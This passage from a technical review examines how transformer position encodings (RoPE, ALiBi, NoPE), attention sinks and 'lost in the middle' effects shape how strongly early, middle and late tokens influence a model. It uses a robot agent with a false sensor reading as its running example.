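$$\rho(g_p) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos g_p & -\sin g_p \\ \sin g_p & \cos g_p \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_p = 10{,}000^{-2(p-1)/d} .$$

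The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about one ten-thousandth of a radian. When the head multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, only the difference between their rotations matters:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_{p=1}^{d/2} \|q_i^{(p)}\|\,\|k_j^{(p)}\| \cos\bigl(\varphi_p - (i-j)\,g_p\bigr) ,$$

where $\varphi_p$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation.

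People often say that RoPE makes attention decay with distance. The claim goes back to Su and colleagues, who introduced the encoding in 2021, and *CoCA* (2023) restates their argument. Write $h_p$ for the product of the query and key pairs, treated as complex numbers, and $\Delta$ for the distance. Leaving out the factor $1/\sqrt d$, the score then satisfies

$$|s(\Delta)| \le \Bigl(\max_p |h_{p+1}-h_p|\Bigr) \sum_{p} |S_{p+1}|, \qquad S_p = \sum_{u<p} e^{\mathrm{i}\Delta g_u} ,$$

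and the sum on the right tends to shrink as the distance grows.

This bound limits only the size of the score, which can still rise or fall with distance. A token with a score near zero can have substantial weight. If its score rises from −3 to 0 as the token moves further away, its unnormalised weight increases about twentyfold. Rotation leaves the lengths of queries and keys unchanged, so the logit always stays between $-\|q_i\|\|k_j\|/\sqrt d$ and $+\|q_i\|\|k_j\|/\sqrt d$, whereas ALiBi's penalty grows without limit as distance increases.

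Decay does appear when the query and key point the same way before rotation. If both consist entirely of ones, the score is proportional to the average of $\cos(\Delta g_p)$ over all pairs. With very many pairs, this average is 0.97 at a distance of 1, 0.68 at 10, 0.44 at 100 and 0.19 at 1,000. Even here, the score falls by only about a quarter of its starting value with each tenfold increase in distance.

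Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues argue in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that this case is unrealistic. For any query and any distance, they construct a key whose score peaks at that distance, by rotating the key in advance so that the positional rotation aligns it with the query. They also prove that if queries and keys are independent Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance.

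The Gaussian case describes a network before training, whose vectors have no preferred direction. This is why Chowdhury could remove RoPE from an untrained network without changing its U-shape. This result doesn't support Chowdhury's broader claim that efforts to flatten position encodings, including ALiBi, misunderstand the network's geometry. Trained queries and keys do have preferred directions, and ALiBi is not a rotation, so it penalises distant tokens even when the weights are random.

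### Fast and slow rotations in trained heads

Barbero and colleagues examined the language model Gemma 7B, whose heads each have 128 pairs. The lengths of a pair's query and key parts limit how much the pair can add to the logit, so they averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs had by far the greatest lengths. The fast pairs mattered mainly in a few heads of the first and last layers. One head in the first layer attended to the current token and another to the token just before it, whatever the tokens were.

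Fast rotations suit such heads because a small shift in position changes the score a lot. Suppose the fastest pair contributes 10 to the logit when query and key line up. It contributes 5.4 one token away and −9.9 three tokens away. Six tokens away, the arrow has nearly completed a turn and the contribution is back at 9.6, so a head needs several fast pairs that turn at different speeds to single out one position. Barbero and colleagues prove that heads with RoPE can learn these patterns to any required sharpness, while heads without a position encoding cannot.

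By contrast, if the slowest pair contributes 10 to the attention score at distance zero, it still contributes 9.95 at a distance of 1,000, which lowers the token's weight by only 5 per cent. The slowest ALiBi head cuts the weight by 98 per cent at the same distance. Wu and colleagues prove that RoPE weights decay with distance, roughly as $e^{-c(i-j)^2 g^2}$, but their main result covers only a single slow pair with speed $g$, a query and key that start out almost aligned, and a context short enough for the rotation to stay within half a turn. They also note that the effect is much weaker than ALiBi's.

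Barbero and colleagues found that removing RoPE's slowest rotations did no harm, which is evidence against the idea that RoPE is useful because of slow decay over long distances. They trained models of 2 billion parameters with a context of 8,000 tokens and left the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated, a variant they call p-RoPE. On Wikipedia text, perplexity was 4.44 with p-RoPE, 4.46 with full RoPE and 4.86 with no position encoding. The gain over full RoPE is too small to count for much, and on a second dataset the two were practically equal. Barbero and colleagues suspect that heads use the slow pairs to match tokens by meaning, and that distance interferes with this matching.

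So RoPE does not force an agent to forget. If a robot's model had attention heads like Gemma's, a previous-token head would attend to each token of the false observation only once. But a head that attends to readings about the aisle could do so just as well when the observation was at the far end of the context window.

### Decay in each layer, accumulation over many

A distance penalty applies to each layer separately, but the mask's advantage for early tokens builds up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues work out how the two combine in a network without residual connections. Take ALiBi with one slope $m$ in every layer. A chain of hops that covers $x$ positions in total has the penalty factor $e^{-mx}$, however the distance is divided among the hops, so relay does not escape the penalty. But the number of possible chains grows with $x$. For $t+1$ layers, the share of a token $x$ positions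 back is, up to constant factors,

$$\binom{t+x}{x}\, e^{-mx} ,$$

which is greatest near $x^* = t/(e^m-1)$.

The random walk back through the layers explains where this peak lies. Far from the start of the context, and with equal content scores, one ALiBi layer with slope $m$ moves the walk back by $1/(e^m-1)$ positions on average, which is 1.5 positions for slope 1/2 and about 255 for slope 1/256. With 24 layers, the peak lies 35 tokens back for slope 1/2 and almost 5,900 back for slope 1/256. In a context of 2,048 tokens, the peak for slope 1/256 would lie before the first token, so influence concentrates on the earliest tokens. Adding layers moves the peak further back, until the collapse onto the first token dominates.

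Residual connections shorten these distances. If attention contributes a share of 0.05 at each of 24 layers, the walk makes 1.2 hops on average and goes back about 2 tokens with the steep slope and 300 with the shallow one. Wu and colleagues' formula also doesn't specify constant factors, which can compound over the layers, so it predicts the direction of the trade-off more reliably than the position of the peak.

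They tested the direction on the small item-matching networks described earlier, using training data with no preferred position. In each test sequence, the item matching the query appeared in two places, for example first and last, but only one copy had the right label. Swapping the two places keeps the content the same, so the resulting difference in accuracy measures the network's preference for a position. Averaged over five runs, with 10,000 sequences per test set, more layers increased the preference for early items under every encoding. ALiBi's penalty reduced this preference substantially, and RoPE reduced it less. The sequences were only 17 tokens long, too short for a slow rotation to have any effect, so RoPE's effect presumably came from faster-rotating pairs, which the single-pair theorem does not cover.

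The measured profiles of large models are consistent with this. Herasimchyk and colleagues found U-shapes in both an ALiBi model and a RoPE model at 256 tokens. At that distance, an ALiBi head with slope 1/256 still keeps 37 per cent of a token's weight, enough for early tokens to benefit from the mask. Their proof that an encoding moves influence towards recent tokens assumes that scores never fall as tokens get nearer. ALiBi's penalty meets this condition, but RoPE's cosines in general do not.

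### Recency without a position encoding

Recent tokens can gain an advantage even when the attention logit has no positional term. One source is layer normalisation, which rescales each position's vector to a standard size. According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that layer normalisation makes second-layer attention scores favour recent tokens, with or without residual connections.

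A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the tokens be unrelated vectors of length 1, and let the first layer average evenly over everything up to each position. The inner product of state $i$ with any earlier state $j$ is then $1/i$, which doesn't depend on $j$. But state $j$ averages $j$ unrelated vectors and has length $1/\sqrt j$, so early states are the longest. Rescaling all states to length 1 removes this difference, and the inner product becomes $\sqrt{j/i}$. For the state at position 1,000, the inner product is 0.1 with the state at position 10 and 0.95 with the state at position 900.

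A residual connection, which adds each token's own vector back, preserves the order but makes similarity change very little with position. From position 1,000, the similarity then varies by less than 2 per cent between positions 100 and 999. Kim and colleagues' result also concerns the order of attention scores in one layer, and Herasimchyk and colleagues could predict average influence well without a separate term for normalisation. This effect is probably a minor source of recency in large models.

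Layers with a limited view produce a stronger effect. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, studied models that alternate sliding-window layers with global layers, which read the whole context. The global layers have no position encoding, an arrangement known as NoPE. If a window of $w$ tokens averages unrelated vectors evenly, its outputs at two positions a distance $\Delta$ apart share $w-\Delta$ of their $w$ ingredients. The similarity between them is therefore

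$$c(\Delta) = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\Delta}{w}\right) .$$

With a window of 128 tokens, the similarity between two outputs is 0.99 for neighbours, 0.5 at a distance of 64 and zero from 128 onwards, regardless of context length. In a global layer, each average covers more tokens as the context grows, so nearby outputs become hard to tell apart. At position 1,000, two outputs ten tokens apart have a similarity of 0.995.

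A later global layer can attend more to tokens with similar states if its query and key matrices give similar states high scores. Random matrices don't do this on average, so Dawes and colleagues predicted that the preference for recent tokens would be present in the states from the start but would appear in the global logits only with training. They trained models of 120 and 350 million parameters on sequences of 8,192 tokens, with windows from 64 to 4,096, and averaged the global logits over 184,320 pairs of positions at each distance. The logits were nearly the same at every distance at first, but became higher for recent tokens early in training.

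Smaller windows gave stronger recency in the states and lower prediction error, despite using less computation. When the windowed layers also had no position encoding, models with large windows failed to learn language properly. This suggests the models need some signal of distance, but changing the window changes more than recency, and Dawes and colleagues don't claim to have isolated recency's role. The preference for recent tokens also appeared when the input was random tokens, so the statistics of language can't fully explain it, but it carried over to the logits less consistently with random input.

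In the simple calculation, all tokens outside the window are equally dissimilar to the current one. Local mixing can therefore favour the last hundred or so tokens over all earlier ones without giving a token 4,000 positions back less influence than one 1,000 positions back.

### What current open models combine

ALiBi was used mostly in an earlier generation of open models, such as BLOOM, MPT and one of the Falcon models. RoPE then became the usual choice, often with slower rotations for long contexts. Llama 3, for example, uses a base of 500,000 in the formula for $g_p$, up from 10,000. Newer models often mix layer types. Dawes and colleagues trace a shift in the global layers of these hybrids, from RoPE in Gemma 2 (2024) to p-RoPE in Qwen3-Next (2025) and no encoding in Kimi K3 (2026).

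Kimi K3 has 93 layers. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), 24 of them are global attention layers without position encoding, and the other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention. A layer of the latter type keeps no list of past tokens. It stores associations between keys and values in a matrix $W$ of fixed size, which it updates at every token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) gives the update as

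$$W_i = W_{i-1} D_i + \beta_i\,\bigl(v_i - W_{i-1} D_i \kappa_i\bigr)\,\kappa_i^{\top} ,$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the transformed key, $v_i$ the value and $\beta_i$ the strength of the new entry. The diagonal matrix $D_i$ holds a separate retention factor for each channel of the memory. A channel that retains 99 per cent per token keeps 0.00004 of an entry after 1,000 tokens, while one that retains 99.9 per cent keeps 0.37. As with ALiBi's slopes, the slowest channels determine how long the memory lasts, but here the factors depend on the input.

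The bracket in the update adds a way of forgetting that ALiBi lacks. It contains the difference between the new value and the value the memory already returns for the same key. If $\beta_i$ is 1 and the key has length 1, the new value completely replaces the old one for that key. A later, correct reading of the aisle could then erase the false one, provided the model gave both the same key.

Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Rotary Position Embedding*, argue that a good sequence model needs both rotation, which encodes relative position, and decay, which discards old content. Kimi K3 gets its decay from the Delta Attention layers. Its global layers apply no explicit distance penalty, so any recency bias they have comes from the states they receive and from what their heads have learned. These layers can still give most of their attention to an old token if its content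 matches the query well enough.

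## Attention sinks and the spread of perturbations

In most trained language models, the token that gets the most attention is usually the first one in the context, even though it contains nothing relevant. Heads in almost every layer attend to it whatever the text is about. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 210 studies of these attention sinks and defines a sink as a token that receives a great deal of attention but carries very little information. By that definition, sinks also occur at strong delimiters in language models, at separator tokens in BERT and at patches of plain background in image models.

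A sink matters for the robot because attention that goes to the first token doesn't go to the false reading from step 20. Whether this protects later actions depends on what the sink contributes to the output and how the false reading competes with it for attention.

### A failure in streaming models

A language model generating text normally stores the keys and values of past tokens so that it needn't recompute them for each new one. This cache grows with the text, and one way to limit it is to keep only the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), Xiao and colleagues found that the model fails under this scheme once the first few tokens are dropped. With only the latest 1,024 tokens cached, perplexity was 5,158, whereas a working model scores in single or double figures. Putting the first tokens back returned perplexity to roughly its normal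 level.

The first tokens have little bearing on a text thousands of words later, so the model can hardly have been missing their information. Attention maps showed that heads had been giving them a large share of their attention all along, and Xiao and colleagues named them attention sinks. Their remedy, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens permanently and slides the window over the rest. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, models then stay stable over more than four million tokens. (They don't remember four million tokens. Everything between the first four and the recent window has left the store.)

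### How the first token attracts attention

Because attention weights add up to 1, a head must always attend to something. Suppose that a head responds to readings about the aisle and that its context of 1,000 tokens contains none. If all logits are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.001, and the head adds an average of irrelevant values to the state. If the first token instead has a logit of 10 and a value vector of length zero, it takes 96 per cent of the attention and contributes nothing, so the head's output shrinks to about 4 per cent of what it was. A relevant token with a logit of 12 would still get a weight of 0.88, so the head can stay nearly inactive until a match appears.

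*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys and values have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The first token's key still gets high attention logits because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

To compare models, they count heads. For each head they average the attention that positions 1 to $T$ give to token 1, and they count the head if the average exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The sink rate is the share of such heads among all $H$ heads in each of the $L$ layers:

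$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha^{(l,h)}_{i1} > \varepsilon\right).$$

They use $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$. The rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons need a fixed $T$. They chose 0.3 because it is strict without being very sensitive to $T$; even attention would give an average of 0.07. Llama 3 8B had a sink rate of 99 per cent on natural text and 91 per cent on random tokens. When one repeated token filled the whole context, the rate fell to zero. Identical tokens get identical states in this model, so each looks like a first token and they share the attention.

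An untrained network spreads its attention almost evenly, so its sink rate at this threshold is zero. When Gu and colleagues trained a model of about 60 million parameters, sinks appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Both results count against Chowdhury's claim that the geometry of the causal mask forces sinks into existence before training makes use of them. The mask does give early tokens an advantage before training, but in influence rather than attention weight.

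### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks slow the repeated mixing that makes all states alike, because a head that puts most of its attention on a token with a very small value vector leaves each position's state almost unchanged. They bound one token's influence on another by adding up attention weights along all paths between the two positions. From this bound, they predict that sinks are stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

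They tested the second prediction by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, with different context lengths. Models trained on 128-token contexts had essentially no sinks, and the sink rate generally rose with the context length, while the validation losses stayed comparable. For the first prediction they used the Llama 3.1 family, with 170 texts from varied sources, the first 64 tokens of each, and a stricter threshold of 0.8:

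| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink rate at threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29% |

The paper's introduction says that almost 80 per cent of the attention in the 405B model goes to the start token, the special marker that opens every text. The figure in the table is a share of heads, which implies only that the start token gets at least 62 per cent of the attention on average (0.78 times 0.8). Three models from one family are also weak evidence for a general rule that sinks strengthen with model size. Among the five families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia had clearly stronger sinks in larger models, but they used a lower threshold, and a small model that already scores 99 per cent has little room to increase.

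The experiment most relevant to a false reading used Gemma 7B. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a paragraph about Shakespeare, from "greatest" to "best", which kept the number of tokens the same. They measured how much the internal states changed across positions and layers, with and without the start token. The states changed much more without it. In attention maps from four heads, the attention that had rested on the start token spread smoothly over the text when the token was missing. This may explain the larger effect, because more attention then reached the changed word and the positions already affected by it.

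This experiment covers one word in one text, and the paper shows the result as a picture, without a number for the difference. The experiment also measures internal states, which can change a lot without changing the output. A bigger problem is that removing the start token damages the model. In the same paper, a 120-million-parameter model that had always seen a start token in training had a sink rate of 90.84 per cent and a loss of 2.69 with the token. Without it, the sink rate was 0.05 per cent and the loss was 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. If Gemma depends on its start token as heavily, the experiment compares a working model with a broken one. The result matches the theory's prediction, but a clean test would compare two working models, one with sinks and one without.

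### Competing explanations

The simplest rival account is that sinks let a head do nothing (a "no-op"), as the aisle-seeking head does when there is no aisle reading. Barbero and colleagues found a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to the start token otherwise. In their example, the start token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

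In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), Ran-Milo proves that softmax models need sinks for a task of this type. The model must output the average of past tokens when it meets a trigger and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model whose error approaches zero must put nearly all its attention on a fixed token at every position without a trigger. In a model with several layers, at least one layer must have a sink at one or more of these positions. When Ran-Milo replaced the softmax with an attention function whose weights needn't add up to 1, models solved the task without a sink. The proof covers only one artificial task, but it identifies the softmax as the cause of the sink. It is also compatible with the idea that sinks limit mixing, since a layer mixes tokens less when many of its heads are inactive.

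Neither account explains why the sink is the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token averages over several values, which reduces variance. In Llama-2 7B, the first token therefore leaves the first attention layer as an outlier. A few unusually strong neurons in the feed-forward layer amplify it, and heads attend to it heavily from the next layer on. To test this, Li and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a new sink. The token also became a sink when they amplified its attention output's deviation from the average, but not when they only lengthened the vector.

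GPT-2 forms its sink in a different way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied the version with 124 million parameters on 300 short inputs of language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. The first feed-forward layer turns the position vector that GPT-2 adds to the first token's embedding into a signal with three enormous coordinates. The key matrix then aligns this signal with the query bias, a fixed vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. They disturbed one part at a time and measured the average attention that the second half of the sequence gave to position 1:

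| Change to the network | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's own embedding | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Zero the key matrix at the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
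| Zero it at three random coordinates | 0.563 |

GPT-2's sink depends on the position signal and hardly at all on which word comes first. But sinks also form in models with no query bias, in models with no feed-forward layers, and in models with no position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks arise from different components in different architectures, and that a fix that targets one component may fail in other architectures. They explain how the sink forms but not what purpose it serves. Training produces sinks through several different mechanisms, which suggests that models benefit from them.

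### Do sinks carry information?

Research on image models gives sinks a more active role. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that two different computations can produce the same attention pattern. A no-op sink has a value vector close to zero. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length and adds the same vector to every position that attends to it. In the image model DINOv2, they found no-op sinks mainly in the early and middle layers and broadcast sinks in the deeper ones. The no-op sinks' value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length. Replacing a no-op sink's value with zero or with another sink's value changed little, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value was disruptive. For broadcast sinks, even removing their contribution was harmful.

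Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026) make similar claims about models that combine a language model with images, video or sound in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*. In one such model, two heads gave the sink about the same attention (0.76 and 0.78), but removing the first alone improved the overall score by 1.4 per cent and removing the second alone lowered it by 3.9 per cent. Heavy attention to a sink therefore doesn't make a head redundant. They also zeroed the largest coordinate of the sink's key, which almost eliminated the sink and lowered accuracy on a video benchmark from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent. They take this as evidence that the sink holds useful information. But a no-op account predicts the same loss, because heads that can no longer attend to the sink must attend to something else.

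The causal mask settles part of this dispute, because it makes the first token's state depend on that token alone. The first token can give every later position the same constant vector, but its state cannot contain anything about the rest of the input. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, confirmed that the start token's state is nearly the same across inputs in two vision-language models. When they let the start token attend to the whole prompt at a single layer, its state identified which of 500 inputs it came from with up to 97 per cent accuracy in one of the models, and later tokens attended to it less.

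Image encoders usually have no causal mask, so a sink there can collect information from the entire picture. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that the sinks passed from an image encoder to a language model carry a coarse summary of the scene. Much of the disagreement about what sinks do therefore comes from looking at different tokens. The start token of a causal language model can act as a no-op or a constant bias, while a sink that can see the input can also carry information about it.

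### Consequences for a corrupted token

A sink can damp an error in a token that the head has no reason to attend to. In the example with 1,000 tokens, a change in an irrelevant token's value is multiplied by 0.001 in the head's output without the sink and by 0.00004 with it, a factor 23 times smaller. The reduction applies again at each layer where the error could spread, so the sink also limits relay.

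The false reading about the aisle may not be such a token. If a head attends to aisle readings and gives this one a logit of 12, its weight is 0.99 without the sink and 0.88 with it, so the sink removes only an eighth of the effect. A corruption can also make an irrelevant token look like an aisle reading. If that raises the token's logit from 0 to 12, its weight rises from 0.00004 to 0.88, even with the sink. The Gemma test suggests that the sink lowers the average effect of errors, but it doesn't usefully limit the largest effect.

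The attention a sink receives is also a poor measure of its influence. A start token that is identical in every run has no content that could vary, however much attention it gets, but rollout without the residual path would still attribute most of the output to it. In the version of rollout that Herasimchyk and colleagues corrected, however, a head that attends mainly to a token with a tiny value vector lowers the layer's measured attention share $\lambda_t$. This moves influence towards recent tokens, so a strong sink on the first token can occur with weaker primacy bias.

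The robot's false reading comes after the first token, so the mask also prevents it from altering a first-token sink. This protection doesn't extend to sinks elsewhere. A camera fault could enter a broadcast sink in an image encoder and, through it, affect the representation of the whole frame. Zhu and colleagues' modification would open a similar route for errors in the prompt, since it copies the prompt into a position that all later tokens can read. They measured its effect on accuracy but did not test it with corrupted inputs.

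A wrong word at the first token may do little harm to the sink, since GPT-2 kept its sink when the word's embedding was erased and Llama 3 kept its sink on random text. A fault that gives the sink an ordinary value vector could be much worse, if language models react as Fesser and colleagues' image models did. Evicting the first token can do the most harm, but this depends on training. Barbero and colleagues trained a model on text that did not always start with the same special token. The model formed a sink at whatever token came first, and its loss was nearly the same with an added start token (2.69) as without one (2.70). A program that trims an agent's history should therefore keep the start token if the model always had one in training.

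The small robot agent with K = 30 may have no attention sink. Its window holds 90 tokens, fewer than the 128 at which the language models formed essentially no sinks, although nobody has checked whether this carries over to agents. Its program also reruns the shortened list at every step, so a different token becomes first each time. The false reading is never first, because the reward token from the same time step comes before it and both leave the window together.

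### Models without sinks

If sinks arise because attention weights must add up to 1, relaxing that rule should remove them. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation, which computes each weight independently of the others. Two less drastic changes have since been used in large models.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models keep the softmax but add a learned number $b_h$ to each head, which acts as the logit of a token that doesn't exist:

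$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{u \le i} e^{s_{iu}}} .$$

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share of attention that goes to this sink logit and does not rescale the other weights. A head's total weight on real tokens can therefore be well below 1. Wang's *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that in the 20-billion-parameter version, the sink logit absorbs between 34 and 48 per cent of the attention, and the first token's value vector has a normal length.

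The other change is gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a factor computed from the current token's state. A factor near zero switches the head off directly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports results by Qiu and colleagues for a 15-billion-parameter model. A separate gate for each head cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, while a gate shared by all heads left it at 30.1 per cent. With the context extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on the long-context benchmark RULER and the ungated model scored 31.7. The gate has to respond to the input, because fixed gates did not suppress sinks in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). Gating may also leave some sinks in place. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, it eliminated the no-op sinks but increased the broadcast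 ones.

These models could provide the clean comparison that the Gemma test lacked, because they work normally without a first-token sink. Nobody seems to have changed one input word in them and followed the effect. The nearest experiment is Wang's, which corrupts value vectors inside the network. Wang trained matched models with and without a sink logit and picked out, in each head, the quarter of value vectors with the smallest lengths. To each of these, Wang added a vector taken from an unrelated text, scaled to a multiple (the dose) of the head's median value length. The increase in prediction loss was:

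| Model | Dose 0.4 | Dose 0.8 | Dose 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, standard attention | 0.110 | 2.63 | 4.95 |
| 124M, sink logit | 0.021 | 0.13 | 3.16 |
| 350M, standard attention | 0.119 | 0.86 | 5.92 |
| 350M, sink logit | 0.015 | 0.10 | 5.05 |

The sink logit reduced the damage by a factor of five to twenty at the two lower doses and by much less at the highest. Wang attributes the reduction to lower exposure: in the 350M models, 46 per cent of the attention fell on the corrupted vectors with standard attention and 13 per cent with the sink logit. However, the attack differed slightly between the two designs, because a sink logit has no value vector to corrupt. In a standard model, the first token's value vector is among the shortest, so the corruption probably hit the sink itself. Fesser and colleagues found that corrupting the sink was disruptive in image models.

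The comparison uses one training run per design. A false sensor reading would enter as a token, with a changed key as well as a changed value. If its logit is high enough, the head will attend to it whether the model uses a sink logit or an ordinary sink.

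## Lost in the middle as a task result

Tests of task accuracy measure whether a model can find the one fact it needs in a long input, which an average profile of influence doesn't show. In 2023, several language models did much worse on these tests when the fact was in the middle, though the gap has since shrunk a great deal. The results don't support the idea that a false statement does less harm at the positions where models tend to miss true ones, which is the question that matters for the robot.

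### The original experiments

The name comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, final version 2024). In the main task, models answered 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. One passage contained the answer. The rest were distractors, the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. Liu and colleagues varied the position of the answer passage in the list. They also tested each model with the answer passage alone, and with no passages, so that it had to answer from memory.

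The preprint, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), gives the full results. With 20 passages, or about 3,000 tokens, the models answered these percentages of the questions correctly:

| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
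| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

With the answer in the tenth passage, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below the 56.1 it got with no passages, so it can't simply have ignored them. Either the distractors or the instruction to use the search results made it miss questions it had answered correctly without passages.

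The shape of the curve varies among the other models. For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, accuracy differs by less than 5 points between the best and worst positions, but the nineteen distractors lower it by 16 and 26 points, respectively, even at the best position. LongChat-13B's accuracy is high when the answer comes first and hardly recovers when it comes last. MPT, which uses ALiBi, does best when the answer comes last.

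The second task used almost no natural language. Each model received 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the value that belonged to a given key. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT did worst on pairs in the middle. With 300 pairs, the long-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent at its worst position. When Liu and colleagues put the key before the pairs as well as after them, that model returned every value correctly. This may be because the causal mask prevents a pair's internal states from reflecting a key that comes later, whereas if the key comes first, the model can mark the match as it processes the pairs. The same change barely altered the curves for the Wikipedia questions, so the two tasks must be hard for partly different reasons.

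Results from Flan-UL2 limit how much of the U-shape the causal mask can explain. The model's encoder has no causal mask, and its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points with position on inputs within its training length, but it also showed a U-shape on longer inputs.

### How large the gap is now

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the 20-passage test on newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. It had been 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most models still had a slight U-shape, and some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

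A two-point gap is about ten questions out of 500. Noise alone would produce some gap between the best and worst of five scores, so one of this size in a single model is weak evidence of bias. Li and colleagues also used random passages as distractors, which are easier to rule out than the closely related ones in the original test. That probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, because the 2023 models also had a U-shaped curve with random distractors.

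Letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before answering flattened the curve further. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with this reasoning than without. In 25 of them, the version without reasoning failed to reconcile conflicting passages, and in 18 it missed the most relevant passage. In the other 22, the reason for the difference was unclear.

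The effect can disappear on simple questions of fact. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a test from Google, McKinnon (2025) inserted 20 invented pieces of dialogue at even intervals into the transcript of the television series *Friends*. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered all 26 questions about them at each of seven lengths, the longest of which was 647,000 words and filled 92 per cent of the model's context window. Each position had only one or two questions, so the test would have revealed a collapse in the middle but not a gap of five percentage points. The test also left out conflicting facts and questions that need more than one fact.

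Position also had little effect in short prompts. In *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Shamay (2026) asked 11 model configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to rate the relevance of ten workplace messages in prompts of 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. With the relevant messages in the middle, performance was not detectably different from the average for the start and end. But the study had little power to detect a small drop, and exploratory runs with 30 messages hinted that putting the relevant ones in the middle did hurt performance.

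### Longer inputs and harder tasks

Studies disagree partly because they filled different fractions of the context window. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) measured input length as a fraction of each model's window, for six open models with windows between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. They put a short passage at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text and asked true-or-false questions about it. The U-shape was clear when the input filled up to half the window. Beyond that, accuracy for passages at the start dropped to or below the level for the middle, while accuracy for passages at the end held up. With a full window, Llama-3-70B was most accurate when the passage was at the end and least accurate when it was at the start.

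*HELMET* (2024), an earlier benchmark, tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and similarly found that in long ones, models often used facts in the middle better than facts at the start. The mask alone doesn't easily explain this, since the advantage it gives early tokens doesn't fade as the window fills up. Veseli and colleagues suspect that models learn their preference for the start from training on mostly short sequences. For an agent, an early observation may therefore go from a favoured position to the worst one as the history after it grows.

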